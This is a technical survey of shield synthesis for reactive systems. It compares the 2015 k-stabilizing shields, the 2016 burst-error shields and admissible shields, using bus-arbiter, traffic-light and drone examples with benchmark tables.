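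For the crossing, the tool found a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. The circuit has 5 latches, which store one bit each, and 41 gates after optimization. Its behaviour needs only three states, which two latches could encode, but the tool builds the shield directly from the game states, most of which are unreachable or equivalent to others.

The run with the two planted bugs illustrates how the violation monitor works. The controller makes an illegal direct switch at step 7 and ignores an emergency vehicle at step 12.

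| Step | Tracked states | p | Controller | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | F | 0 | rg | rg |
| 7 | F | 0 | gr (wrong) | rr |
| 8 | FB | 0 | gr | gr |
| 9 | H | 0 | gr | gr |
| 11 | B | 0 | rr | rr |
| 12 | B | 1 | rg (wrong) | rr |
| 13 | B | 0 | rr | rr |

At step 8 the controller emits gr again. The monitor accepts this output because it is correct from B, though a monitor that tracked only F would have recorded another error. The shield can copy the output because the shield's own last output was rr. At step 12, rr is the only legal output, so the monitor has only one state to track afterwards.

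Bloem and colleagues also tried the method on ten rules from a collection of common specification patterns in linear temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events. Some patterns require that something happen eventually, which a safety automaton cannot express, so they replaced "eventually" with a maximum number of steps. Shields for most of the patterns without such a limit took less than half a second to build and had at most 14 gates.

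With long limits, the results depend heavily on the pattern. Pattern 6 requires an event p to happen. With a limit of 256 steps, its automaton has 259 states, and the tool took 33 seconds to build a shield with 134 gates. The computation needed grows much faster for pattern 10, which requires that, whenever q holds and r does not, p must occur before r.

| Limit in pattern 10 | Automaton states | Time (seconds) | Gates |
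|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14 | 5.4 | 2,901 |
| 14 | 16 | 38 | 6,020 |
| 16 | 18 | 377 | 13,140 |

Four more states increase the synthesis time about 70-fold. Könighofer and colleagues later explained that the monitor must track many states after an error for some patterns and few for others. In pattern 6, the design errs only if it reaches the last permitted step without outputting p. The only correct output at that step is p, so the monitor has one state to continue from.

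In pattern 10, suppose the design controls p and r and wrongly emits r while p is still due. It could have emitted p, which would have met the requirement, or neither signal, which would have left the requirement open with one step fewer to meet it, so the monitor has to track both possibilities. If q then occurs again, one tracked state starts a new countdown while the other continues the old one, and later errors can add more countdowns. When Wu and colleagues re-ran the algorithm, the shields for pattern 10 had 15, 109 and 753 states for limits of 4, 8 and 12. The shield for pattern 6 with a limit of 256 had only 259 states.

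The hardest tests used rules for an arbiter on ARM's AMBA bus, a standard connection between the components of a chip. The arbiter decides which component may use the bus. In the table, G1 to G5 are guarantees from the arbiter's specification.

| Guarantees | Automaton states | Inputs | Outputs | Smallest k | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| G1, G2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
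| G1, G2, G3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| G1, G2, G4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 |
| G1, G3, G4 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 65 |
| G1, G2, G3, G5 | 18 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 242 |
| G2, G3, G4 | 17 | 3 | 6 | unknown | over 3,600 |
| G1, G2, G4, G5 | 12 | 3 | 7 | unknown | over 3,600 |
| G1, G3, G4, G5 | 23 | 3 | 6 | unknown | over 3,600 |

The number of automaton states alone does not predict the time. Of the two sets with 12 states, one took a tenth of a second, while the other, which has seven outputs instead of three, ran for more than an hour. Bloem and colleagues attribute the three time-outs to large numbers of states and signals, and argue that they matter little in practice because critical rules are usually few and simple. That is plausible for rules that need no memory, such as "never both green", but the argument is weaker for rules with deadlines, since pattern 10 is a single, common rule and became slow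 at 18 states.

The time-outs may have another cause. Könighofer and colleagues reported in 2017 that none of the three sets has a k-stabilizing shield. If so, the search over k could never have succeeded, and the Büchi test would have been the right tool. For G1, G2, G4 and G5, however, Wu and colleagues list a k-stabilizing shield with 101 states, which the 2015 algorithm found after 3,993 seconds. This contradicts the 2017 result, although both groups give the automaton 12 states. The search may have needed only a few more minutes for that set.

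### One corrected bit and a lost transfer

Guarantee 3 of the bus arbiter is another case in which a brief correction has a longer effect. It covers a locked burst, a series of four transfers that nothing may interrupt. Once a burst starts, the arbiter must not start another access until the bus has been ready in four steps, counting the starting step if the bus was ready then.

Bloem and colleagues deliberately added a bug to the arbiter. The arbiter doesn't check whether the bus is ready when a burst starts, and always counts the starting step as one of the four ready steps. In the run below, the bus is not ready at step 3, so the arbiter's count is one step ahead of the correct one. The two middle columns show how many more ready steps the current burst needs.

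| Step | Bus ready | Correct count | Arbiter's count | Arbiter's start signal | Shield's start signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | idle | idle | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | yes | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | yes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | yes | 1 | idle | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 8 | yes | idle | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | yes | idle | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | yes | idle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | yes | idle | idle | 0 | 0 |

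At step 7 the arbiter starts a new burst one step too early, and the 1-stabilizing shield changes the start signal from 1 to 0. This is the only bit the shield changes in the whole run, so its outputs match the arbiter's again from step 8.

But the arbiter does not receive the correction. Its internal state still records a burst in progress, so it sends no start signal until that burst would have ended. The whole second burst is lost, and the bus stays idle during steps 8, 9 and 10, although the rule would have permitted a new burst from step 8. These idle steps do not count as deviation, because the shield copies the arbiter's start signal, which is 0 in those steps.

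A k-stabilizing shield has to drop the burst however large k is, because sending it late loses the game. With k = 2, the limit on deviation would let the shield send the missing start signal at step 8, one step late. The bus would then be busy until it had been ready in four steps. The environment controls when the bus is ready, so it could keep the burst running until the recovery phase was over, for any k. The violation monitor would meanwhile treat the arbiter as idle, so the arbiter could correctly start another burst. The shield would have to copy that start signal while its own burst was still running, which Guarantee 3 forbids.

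## Errors in quick succession: the burst-error shield of 2016

The 2015 shield can stay in fail-safe mode permanently if errors arrive close together, which even rare errors sometimes do. *Safety Guards* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2017) defines a burst error as a contiguous sequence of errors and gives radiation interference and memory failure as causes. Either can corrupt a few outputs in a row and then stop.

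Wu and colleagues proposed a shield for errors in quick succession in 2016. They objected that fail-safe mode can long outlast the fault that triggered it. After two bad steps, a bus arbiter may work correctly from then on while its shield denies every request, which obeys the safety rules but makes the bus useless. Their burst-error shield has no fail-safe mode, and they designed it to follow the system again as soon as the errors stop.

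### Two errors and their aftermath

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a specification that has one input bit and two output bits. Its automaton has two safe states, 0 and 1, and starts in 0. The table lists the legal outputs and the states they lead to.

| State | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 or 10 to state 0; 01 to state 1 | any output to state 1 |
| 1 | 10 to state 0; 01 to state 1 | 01, 10 or 11 to state 1 |

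In the run below, the design errs at steps 3 and 4 and is correct from step 5.

| Step | Input | Design | 2015 shield | Burst-error shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 0 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 (wrong) | 01 | 01 |
| 4 | 0 | 11 (wrong) | 01 | 01 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 00 | 01 | 00 |
| 8 | 0 | 00 | 01 | 00 |

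The 2015 shield in this run is 2-stabilizing, so the second error sends it into fail-safe mode, and it emits 01 from then on. This is always safe, because 01 is legal in both states under either input. But the shield keeps changing every output even though the design makes no more mistakes. The burst-error shield makes the same two corrections, then copies the design's output again from step 5.

Wu and colleagues say that no 1-stabilizing shield exists for this specification, but their own automaton allows one. Every output that is legal in state 1 is also legal in state 0 and leads to the same state, much as state B covered the other two states at the highway crossing. A shield that corrects 11 to 10 instead of 01 ends up in state 0 and can therefore copy anything the violation monitor accepts next. It recovers within one step and never enters fail-safe mode. A better correction would have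 been enough in this example, but the objection does hold for specifications whose smallest k is 2 or more, such as the bus guarantees G1, G2 and G4 together.

### Replacing unsafe states with guesses

The new method also builds a safety game from monitors. The correctness monitor, Q, is a copy of the specification automaton that reads the shield's outputs. The error-avoiding monitor, E, determines when the shield may deviate. It combines a new violation monitor, U, which reads the design's outputs, with the two-state deviation monitor from 2015. Neither part has a counter or a fail-safe state.

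To build U, the program copies the specification automaton and finds the edges that lead to an unsafe state. It redirects each of them to a new guessing state, which represents the safe states that the design could have reached with a different output. The guessing state inherits the outgoing edges of all these safe states. If two inherited edges have the same label but lead to different states, the program merges those two states. If either one is unsafe, the program treats the merged state as unsafe and redirects the edge again. It stops when no edge leads to an unsafe state.

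The game then requires the shield to keep Q in its safe states and to deviate from the design exactly when U enters a guessing state. When U enters any other state, including a merged state that contains only safe states, the shield must copy the design.

Wu and colleagues work through a rule for the ARM bus: if the bus is not ready at one step, the arbiter must not start a transfer at the next. The input R is true when the bus is ready, and the output S is the start signal. The automaton is in state 0 when a start is legal and in state 1 when the bus was not ready at the previous step. State 2 is unsafe. The construction proceeds as follows:

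1. In state 1, the signal S leads to state 2. Without S, the automaton would have moved to state 0 if the bus was ready and stayed in state 1 if it was not. The program therefore redirects the edge to a guessing state, 2g, that stands for both 0 and 1.
2. If the arbiter does not emit S in 2g, both possibilities lead to the same state, which is 0 if the bus is ready and 1 if it is not.
3. If the arbiter emits S in 2g while the bus is ready, state 0 leads to 0 but state 1 leads to 2. The merged state contains an unsafe state, so the program replaces it with a second guessing state, 3g, which stands for 0.
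4. If the arbiter emits S in 2g while the bus is not ready, the merged state contains 1 and 2. The program replaces it with a third guessing state, 4g, which stands for 1.

U now has five states, and none of its edges leads to state 2. Together with the three states of Q and the two of the deviation monitor, this gives 30 combinations.

Wu and colleagues reduce the work by first solving the two smaller games, Q and E, separately. The shield can win the full game only from states in which it could also win each of these, so the program starts the elimination for the full game from the pairs of their winning states. In the bus example, Q has two winning states and E has five, one for each state of U, which makes ten pairs. Solving the full game eliminates only two of them.

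The paper calls the result the best recovery strategy and measures deviation by Hamming distance, the number of output bits that differ. But the game encodes neither idea. Its deviation monitor checks only whether the outputs are equal, and the program picks an arbitrary winning strategy. An arbitrary choice would also explain why the shield in the run above corrected 11 to 01 when 10 would have left it in a better position.

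### When a correct output counts as an error

After a first error, the 2015 monitor records another only if an output is wrong from every state it tracks. The new construction, as published, records another if the output is wrong from even one of them. For example, the start signal is legal from one of the two states in 2g and illegal from the other, but it still leads to a guessing state, so the shield has to change it.

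This can block a correct output. In the following run, the bus is not ready at step 1, and the arbiter makes its only mistake at step 2.

| Step | Bus ready | Arbiter's start signal | States in the 2015 monitor | States in the new monitor | 2015 shield | Burst-error shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 1 (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
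| 4 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The start at step 3 is legal because the bus was ready at step 2. The 2015 shield, which is 1-stabilizing for this rule, copies the start. The burst-error shield has to suppress it because 2g still includes state 1.

Part of the problem is that 2g does not use the value of R, which the monitor reads at step 2. With that value, the monitor could have ruled out state 1 at that step, as the 2015 monitor does. A program that split the edge by the value of R before redirecting it would handle this run correctly.

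That repair does not help when the ambiguity is real. Suppose the design in the earlier run had emitted 00 at step 5 instead of 10. The 2015 monitor would have accepted this, because 00 would have been legal if the correct output at step 4 was 10. But the burst-error shield emitted 01 at step 4, which put its own run in state 1, where 00 is illegal, so it would have had to deviate at step 5 as well. This counts as a two-step recovery from the error at step 4 under the 2015 rule, but as a third error followed by an instant recovery under the new rule.

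The claim that burst-error shields recover instantly therefore depends on how the monitor counts errors. These shields deviate only at steps that the monitor records as errors, so by that count no recovery lasts longer than one step. But this monitor records more errors than the 2015 monitor would. An extreme case is the specification with two incompatible output patterns, for which no k-stabilizing shield exists. If the shield outputs one pattern and the design outputs the other, every output from the design can be wrong from one of the tracked states. The shield could then deviate from the design forever, and the monitor would count each step as a new error with an instant recovery.

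The two methods' shields can be compared on size and construction time, since both enforce the whole specification. Comparing recovery times would be misleading because the two monitors use different criteria for when an error has occurred. Wu and colleagues don't report either of two tests that would allow a fair comparison. One would feed both shields the same design outputs and count the steps that each one changes. The other would attach the 2015 monitor to a burst-error shield and use a model checker to search for the longest deviation after an error.

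### Sizes and times on 27 specifications

The researchers used the same tool to build a 2015 shield and a burst-error shield for each of 27 specifications, and recorded whether each 2015 shield could handle a burst error. Thirteen could, four needed at least one more step before they could handle the next error, and ten needed at least two more. Where the 2015 paper gives the smallest k for the same specification, the shields that could handle bursts have k = 1, and the four that needed at least one more step have k = 2. The shields that could handle bursts therefore had no fail-safe mode.

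The table shows a selection. The powertrain rules come from a Toyota benchmark for fuel control, and pattern 10 is the rule from the previous section that p must occur before r.

| Specification | Automaton states | 2015 shield handles bursts | Shield states, 2015 | Shield states, new | Seconds, 2015 | Seconds, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota powertrain | 23 | yes | 38 | 38 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
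| Engine and brake control | 5 | yes | 7 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| p within 512 steps | 515 | yes | 515 | 515 | 509.1 | 54.4 |
| Pattern 10, limit 4 | 6 | yes | 15 | 145 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pattern 10, limit 8 | 10 | yes | 109 | 5,519 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Pattern 10, limit 12 | 14 | yes | 753 | 27,338 | 6.3 | 1,414.5 |
| AMBA G1, G2, G3 | 12 | yes | 22 | 22 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| AMBA G1, G2, G4 | 8 | no (1 step) | 61 | 78 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
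| AMBA G1, G3, G4 | 15 | no (1 step) | 231 | 640 | 55.6 | 97.6 |
| AMBA G1, G2, G3, G5 | 18 | no (1 step) | 370 | 1,405 | 191.8 | 61.8 |
| AMBA G1, G2, G4, G5 | 12 | no (1 step) | 101 | 253 | 3,992.9 | 472.9 |
| AMBA G4, G5, G6 | 26 | no (2 steps) | 252 | 205 | 117.9 | 26.4 |
| AMBA G5, G6, G10 | 31 | no (2 steps) | 329 | 396 | 9.8 | 31.4 |

For G1, G2 and G4, the new method removes fail-safe mode while increasing the shield from only 61 states to 78, and the tool builds it in about a third of the time. In the worst case, Pattern 10 with a limit of 12, the new shield has 36 times as many states and takes 225 times as long to build, even though the 2015 shield could already handle bursts there. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower cases to a much larger game graph. The new error rule probably contributes, since each output that is wrong from only some of the tracked states can create another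 guessing state.

The difference in hardware, at least in memory, is smaller than the difference in state counts. A shield with 753 states needs 10 bits to store its state, and one with 27,338 states needs 15. The counts also depend on which winning strategy the tool happens to pick, so a gap as small as 61 against 78 means little. Without the shortcut of solving the smaller games first, the tool produced a shield with 95,357 states for the same pattern and limit, and one with 69 states for G1, G2 and G4.

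The new method is faster than the 2015 method for 12 specifications, slower for 12 and equally fast for 3. It is faster on some specifications for at least two reasons. For "p within 512 steps", it took 511.0 seconds without the shortcut, almost exactly as long as the 2015 method, so the whole gain comes from the shortcut. The shortcut would probably help the 2015 method too, since the 2015 game also combines a correctness condition with a separate limit on deviation. For G1, G2, G4 and G5, however, the shortcut saved only about six seconds out of 479. The gain there more likely comes from the new game having no counter, so the tool solves it once instead of trying one value of k after another.

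Wu and colleagues say that the shortcut significantly reduces the time in almost all cases, but their figures show a large effect in only five of the 27, where it cuts the time by a factor of 3 to 12. In eight cases the tool was slightly slower with it.

*Safety Guards* recommends burst-error shields for cars. Its example is a rule that if the driver presses the brake together with or after the accelerator, the brake must engage and the throttle must close. In the sample run, the car's controller leaves the throttle open for two consecutive steps. The shield closes it both times and copies the controller's output again at the next step. But the rule permits only one output in that situation, so the shield doesn't have to guess, and a 1-stabilizing shield would behave the same way. In the table's engine and brake row, both methods likewise produce a seven-state shield that handles bursts.

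### Resetting the counter

Bloem and colleagues had suggested a simpler remedy in 2015, resetting the counter at each error. The shield may then deviate for up to k steps, starting with the step of the latest error, so a burst of n errors in consecutive steps allows at most n + k − 1 steps of deviation.

In the nine-step run, a 2-stabilizing shield with this change could emit the same outputs as the burst-error shield. The error at step 4 would set c to 2 again, and the shield could copy the design from step 5. An output would still count as an error only if it were wrong from every tracked state, so k would keep its original meaning.

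Such a shield can be harder to build. In the original version, a new recovery phase can start only when c is 0 or 1. At that point the shield would have had to copy the next correct output anyway, so its own run must already be compatible with every state the monitor tracks. With resetting, an error can arrive during recovery, before the shield's run is compatible with those states, and the shield must recover from this worse position in the same k steps. Some specifications may therefore need a larger k. Resetting also cannot bound the total length of an interruption, because the shield may deviate for as long as at least one error arrives every k steps.

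Wu and colleagues compare their shields only with the fail-safe version, so their results do not show whether the new monitor improves on resetting the counter. In 2017, Könighofer and colleagues stayed closer to the 2015 approach. They kept the requirement that an output be wrong from every tracked state and made fail-safe mode optional.

*Safety Guards* points out that a design rarely acts as the opponent these games assume, because a design that seldom errs mostly cooperates with its shield. The paper suggests that synthesis methods could take advantage of this cooperation.

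## The admissible shield of 2016: what it promises when recovery cannot be bounded

Humphrey and colleagues introduced the admissible shield in 2016 for a drone mission whose rules allow no k-stabilizing shield. An admissible shield guarantees a bounded recovery wherever one is possible. Where no bound is possible, it chooses corrections that let recovery end as soon as possible if the design's later outputs happen to allow it. It enforces the safety rules in both cases.

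### A specification that allows no finite k

A specification can be easy to satisfy and still allow no bound on recovery. The simplest case is the earlier example of two incompatible output patterns, which Bloem and colleagues represent with an automaton that has no inputs and starts in r0. The table gives the next state for each output.

| State | o1 true, o2 false | o1 false | o1 and o2 both true |
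|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | r1 | r2 | unsafe |
| r1 | r1 | unsafe | unsafe |
| r2 | unsafe | r2 | unsafe |

A machine with a single state could satisfy the specification by emitting "o1 and not o2" forever or "not o1" forever.

If the design's first output sets both bits to true, the violation monitor tracks both r1 and r2, but the shield's correction puts its own run in only one of them. What happens next depends on which pattern the design follows from step 2.

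| Shield's first output | Design's outputs from step 2 | Steps at which the shield deviates |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and not o2 | o1 and not o2 | step 1 only |
| o1 and not o2 | not o1 | every step |
| not o1 | o1 and not o2 | every step |
| not o1 | not o1 | step 1 only |

In the two cases of endless deviation, the design makes no second error. Its output at step 2 is correct from one of the two tracked states, so the monitor drops the other state and accepts everything that follows. But the shield's own run is in the dropped state, where all of the design's outputs are illegal. Resetting the counter at each error would not help, because no further error occurs.

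### A drone that stays one waypoint away

In the drone mission, a human operator gives high-level orders, such as monitoring a location. A planning program turns each order into a series of waypoints and sends the next one to the drone's autopilot at every time step. The operator and the planner together are the design, and the shield sits between them and the autopilot. Errors can come from an overworked operator, a planner that does not account for a rule, or software that corrupts a waypoint on its way to the drone.

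The map has 15 waypoints, loc1 to loc15. It also shows a restricted zone, the path of a possible adversary, and areas with unreliable communication. The shield enforces six rules:

- The drone may fly only to a directly connected waypoint.
- It must not stay where communication is unreliable.
- It must leave the restricted zone within two steps.
- It must not visit locations on the adversary's path more than once in any three steps.
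- If a ground sensor reports a possible target, the drone must visit a suitable waypoint within seven steps.
- If the battery is low, it must return to loc14 within ten steps.

In Humphrey and colleagues' example, the drone is at loc3 when the operator orders it to monitor loc12. The route goes through loc11, and both loc11 and loc12 are in the restricted zone.

| Step | Planner's command | Shield's command |
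|---|---|---|
| 1 | loc11 | loc11 |
| 2 | loc12 | loc12 |
| 3 | loc12 (wrong) | loc15 |
| 4 | loc13 | loc14 |
| 5 | loc12 | loc15 |

At step 3 the planner tells the drone to loiter at loc12, which would break the two-step limit, so the shield sends it to loc15. The planner does not account for this correction and continues as if the drone were at loc12. The operator next orders the drone to loc13, which connects directly to loc12 but not to loc15. The shield can only bring the drone closer, to loc14. The operator then wants the drone to return to loc12, which it cannot reach directly from loc14, so the shield sends it back to loc15.

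After step 5, the planned position is loc12 and the drone is at loc15, just as after step 3. The same two orders can therefore repeat without end. The drone would shuttle between loc14 and loc15 and never return to loc12, the location the operator wanted to monitor. (The paper gives loc15 as the destination of the detour at step 4, evidently a slip for loc13. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* repeated it when it reprinted the example in 2023.)

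This run follows only one series of corrections, so it does not prove that every shield would fail. The layout of the waypoints gives a more general reason. The moves in the example show that loc12, loc13, loc14 and loc15 form a ring in that order, so the waypoint opposite the drone is always two moves away. If the planned position differs from the drone's, it is either the opposite waypoint or one next to it. The planner can therefore always choose the opposite waypoint without breaking the rule about connections, and no move along the ring lets the shield guarantee a match.

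The violation monitor treats step 3 slightly differently from this story. After that step, it tracks the waypoints that the planner could legally have named, which exclude loc12 because staying there was illegal. If loc13 was one of them, the command at step 4 counts as correct, and the whole deviation follows from a single error.

Unlike the shield with two output patterns, the drone's shield can still recover later. It can copy any command to stay at the drone's current waypoint or move to a neighbouring one, as long as the other rules permit the move. After step 4, the planned position is loc13 and the drone is next to it at loc14. If the operator lets the drone loiter at loc13, the planner outputs loc13 again, the drone flies there, and recovery ends.

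Humphrey and colleagues add that the gap can also close when the planner returns to an earlier waypoint. This works if the drone is one waypoint behind the planned position, because the planner then selects the waypoint where the drone already is. In the run above, the return to loc12 did not help because the drone was on the opposite side of the ring.

With the two output patterns, the design can help only immediately after the error. Once it has settled on the pattern the shield did not choose, none of its correct outputs can end the deviation.

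### Recovery for every continuation or for some

Humphrey and colleagues define two forms of k-stabilization to separate these cases. Both start from a correct run followed by a wrong output, which they treat as a transmission error. They assume that the wrong value replaced a correct output, called the intended output below, and that the design continues as if the intended output had been sent.

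A shield adversarially ("adversely" in the paper) k-stabilizes a run if it can follow the design again within k steps for every intended output and every correct continuation. It collaboratively k-stabilizes the run if it can do so for at least one intended output and at least one correct continuation. In both cases, the shield's outputs must satisfy the specification throughout.

The table shows where the definitions require "every" and where they require only "some". The last row is a revised version by Könighofer and colleagues.

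| Form | Wrong output | Intended output | Next k steps | Steps after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 2016 | every | every | every | every |
| Collaborative, 2016 | every | some | some | every |
| Collaborative, 2017 | every | every | some | some |

The continuations include the environment's inputs as well as the design's outputs, so collaborative recovery may depend on a helpful input from the environment, such as a signal that brings the drone home.

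Both definitions cover only correct continuations, so an "adversarial" design makes no further mistakes. In the example with two output patterns, the design is adversarial simply because it follows the pattern that the shield did not choose.

The shield is a Mealy machine fixed before the continuation begins, so its corrections can depend only on what has happened so far. The 2016 formulas could be read as letting the shield choose its corrections in hindsight, because they require that a suitable series of corrections exist for each continuation. In these formulas, the k steps start with the step after the wrong output, whereas in the 2015 definition they include the step of the wrong output.

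The 2017 change matters for the specification with two output patterns. A shield that corrects the first output to "o1 and not o2" meets the 2016 collaborative definition, because that pattern may be the intended one and the design may continue with it. The 2017 definition also requires a way to recover if the intended pattern was "not o1". No such way exists, so no shield meets the 2017 definition for any k. The change matters less for the drone, because its planned and actual positions can still meet after a wrong guess.

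### Combining the two forms state by state

A k-stabilizing shield has to recover within k steps after every possible error. If one error in a single state has no bounded recovery, no k-stabilizing shield exists for the whole specification, even if recovery from all other errors takes one step.

The admissible shield avoids this by treating each situation separately. For every run so far, it must meet one of two conditions:

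- If some shield can adversarially k-stabilize the run, the admissible shield does so too, for the smallest possible k.
- If no shield can do this for any k, the admissible shield collaboratively k-stabilizes the run, again for the smallest possible k.

The drone's rules can produce both situations. Suppose the battery is low, the drone is next to loc14, and only one step remains before the deadline, so the only legal command is loc14. If the planner outputs another waypoint, the shield sends the drone to loc14, and the monitor has only that position to track. The shield can then copy any correct command that comes next, so recovery takes one step.

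When an error occurs on the ring and no deadline is approaching, the shield may have several legal corrections, none of which guarantees recovery. Because of that error, no k-stabilizing shield exists. An admissible shield still guarantees recovery in one step at the battery deadline and relies on cooperation only on the ring.

Humphrey and colleagues call a shield "subgame optimal" if it makes the best available choice from every situation, not only from the start. Their definition of the collaborative version calls a shield optimal if it collaboratively k-stabilizes every run and no shield adversarially stabilizes the run in fewer steps, where "adversarially" appears to be a slip.

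Taken literally, this puts no limit on k in the situations where it matters. If no shield can adversarially stabilize a run, there is nothing to compare against, and a shield that needs ten steps would count as optimal even if another needed two. The comparison should be with other shields that collaboratively stabilize the run. The definition of the admissible shield confirms this reading because it requires a minimal k, and so does the explanation that follows it. Könighofer and colleagues repeated the slip in 2017 but also kept the minimal k requirement.

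The formulas also don't specify what the shield should do if the design doesn't cooperate immediately or makes another error during recovery, because they cover only the first wrong output after a correct run. The accompanying text and the construction both apply the same criterion to every later state. The construction has no fail-safe mode, so a second error starts a new recovery phase and the shield can still recover, although frequent errors can prolong the deviation.

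The name "admissible" comes from game theory, where a strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Könighofer and colleagues say that one strategy dominates another if it never recovers more slowly and recovers faster against at least one opponent. At the crossing of two roads, for example, correcting gg to rr dominates correcting it to rg. With the two output patterns, neither correction dominates, because each is faster for one of the two continuations.

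### Safety does not depend on cooperation

The shield does not need the design's help to keep the system safe, even though it is called "collaborative". As in the 2015 method, the synthesis program solves a safety game, and every winning strategy obeys all the rules whatever the design does. The program then searches these strategies for one that ends recovery as soon as possible.

A hostile design can therefore prevent the shield from handing back control, but it cannot cause a violation. Suppose the design emits "not o1" forever while the shield emits "o1 and not o2". The shield deviates from the design at every step, but all of its outputs are legal.

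The safety game therefore has a solution for every specification that some design could satisfy. The shield can copy the design until the first wrong output and then choose legal outputs itself, forever if necessary, so the method still produces a shield for the drone. Könighofer and colleagues also built admissible shields for the three sets of bus guarantees that, by their account, have no k-stabilizing shield.

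If the 2015 tool produces a shield for k = 2, recovery never takes more than two steps under the 2015 assumptions, but the existence of an admissible shield proves nothing about how long recovery can take. A user of an admissible shield who needs a bound has to find out separately which states have one, and can do so with the Büchi game described earlier.

### How much cooperation the shield needs

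The 2015 shield assumes that errors are far enough apart, whereas the admissible shield assumes that the design's behaviour between errors will let it catch up. Humphrey and colleagues argue that the latter assumption is reasonable for the drone because the operator and planner are not adversarial. Neither has any reason to keep the drone away from its planned position, and surveillance missions often involve loitering.

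Suppose each command during recovery has a one-in-five chance of naming a waypoint the shield can match, independently of the others. The chance that the shield is still deviating after 10 commands is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and after 20 commands it is about 1%. No number of steps guarantees recovery, but a very long deviation is unlikely.

The planner could also end the deviation by itself. Humphrey and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the ground station receives updates on the drone's position. If the planner used these updates, it would plan from loc15 after the correction at step 3, and the shield could copy the planner's next legal command. The endless run occurs only if the planner doesn't use the updates and continues from loc12. The shield has to allow for such a planner because it must work with any design.

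Könighofer and colleagues later avoided the problem differently. In their version of the drone mission, the shield gives the operator a list of safe waypoints before each choice. The operator chooses from the list, so the drone's planned and actual positions don't diverge.

But the absence of hostility is not always enough. Suppose the planner flies the drone around the ring at a steady pace after the correction at step 3. The drone starts at loc15, and the shield can send it around the ring in either direction.

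| Planner's command | Drone sent to loc12 first | Drone sent to loc14 first |
|---|---|---|
| loc13 | loc12 | loc14 |
| loc14 | loc13 | loc14 |
| loc15 | loc14 | loc15 |
| loc12 | loc15 | loc12 |
| loc13 | loc12 | loc13 |

If the shield sends the drone to loc12 first and then keeps moving it towards the planned position in the same direction, the drone stays one waypoint behind forever. If the shield sends it to loc14 first, the planned position reaches loc14 at the next step and recovery ends. The planner behaves the same way in both columns and does not act to avoid the drone.

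The collaborative criterion does not distinguish between these choices. At every step in the middle column, the shield could recover at the next step if the planner repeated its last command. No recovery is shorter, so the move satisfies the criterion even though this planner never repeats a command. The criterion depends only on the best continuation, however unlikely it is. A designer who knew that the planner flies patrols, or that the operator often loiters, could use this to choose between equally ranked corrections, but the 2016 definition provides no way to include such knowledge.

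The assumption fails completely if an attacker controls the commands. The attacker could keep naming the waypoint opposite the drone, and each command could be legal from the planned position. The shield would still make the drone obey all six rules, so the drone would leave the restricted zone in time and return to loc14 when its battery ran low. But the rules do not require the drone to observe the locations the operator has chosen, so it could obey all of them and still fail its mission.

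## How an admissible shield is computed

Humphrey and colleagues compute an admissible shield by solving a safety game and then a Büchi game on the moves that remain. The rule for choosing among those moves comes from game theory, where it was originally about winning rather than speed.

### Dominance by winning and by speed

Classical methods for solving games treat all strategies as equally good from states where none can force a win. Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, objects that the opponent is often not hostile. For example, in a game that models an operating system's scheduler and the applications it schedules, a scheduler that keeps trying to win may succeed even from a state where it cannot force a win.

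Faella therefore compares strategies by dominance. One strategy dominates another if it wins in every case where the other wins, and in at least one case where the other loses. A case is a starting state together with a strategy for the opponent. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. According to *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016), Berwanger showed in 2007 that admissible strategies always exist in infinite games whose only outcomes are winning and losing.

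Faella proves that a strategy is admissible exactly when it meets two conditions at every point that a play can reach under it:

- If some strategy could force a win from that point, this one does.
- If a win is possible only with the opponent's help, this strategy leaves the opponent a way to help.

The main step of the proof shows why dominance rarely ranks strategies in a lost position. Suppose two strategies first differ at a point where neither player can be sure of the outcome. An opponent could help after one move and obstruct after the other, or do the reverse. Each strategy then wins in a case where the other loses, so neither dominates.

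Humphrey and colleagues keep the word "admissible" but compare speed. As in the 2015 game, the opponent controls both the inputs and the design. For a game state g, an opponent strategy e and a shield strategy s, the distance dist(g, e, s) is the number of steps until the play reaches an accepting state that it will visit infinitely often. If the play reaches no such state, the distance is infinite. A strategy s′ dominates s if

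dist(g, e, s′) ≤ dist(g, e, s)

for every g and e, with a strict inequality for at least one pair.

This distance can exceed the actual length of a recovery phase. If recovery ends in a game state that the play never visits again, that state doesn't count, and the distance extends to a later state.

### From the safety game to the Büchi game

The safety game uses the monitors described earlier for the 2015 Büchi test, including the counter d, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the extra output that ends recovery. The game has no fail-safe state, so an error during recovery sets d back to 2.

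The program solves this game and keeps its most permissive strategy. For each game state and each move by the opponent, this strategy lists every output that leads to a surviving state. The program deletes all other moves from the graph. Any shield that uses only the remaining moves obeys the rules and copies the design's output except during recovery. The 2015 test needed two extra bits to enforce these conditions inside the Büchi game.

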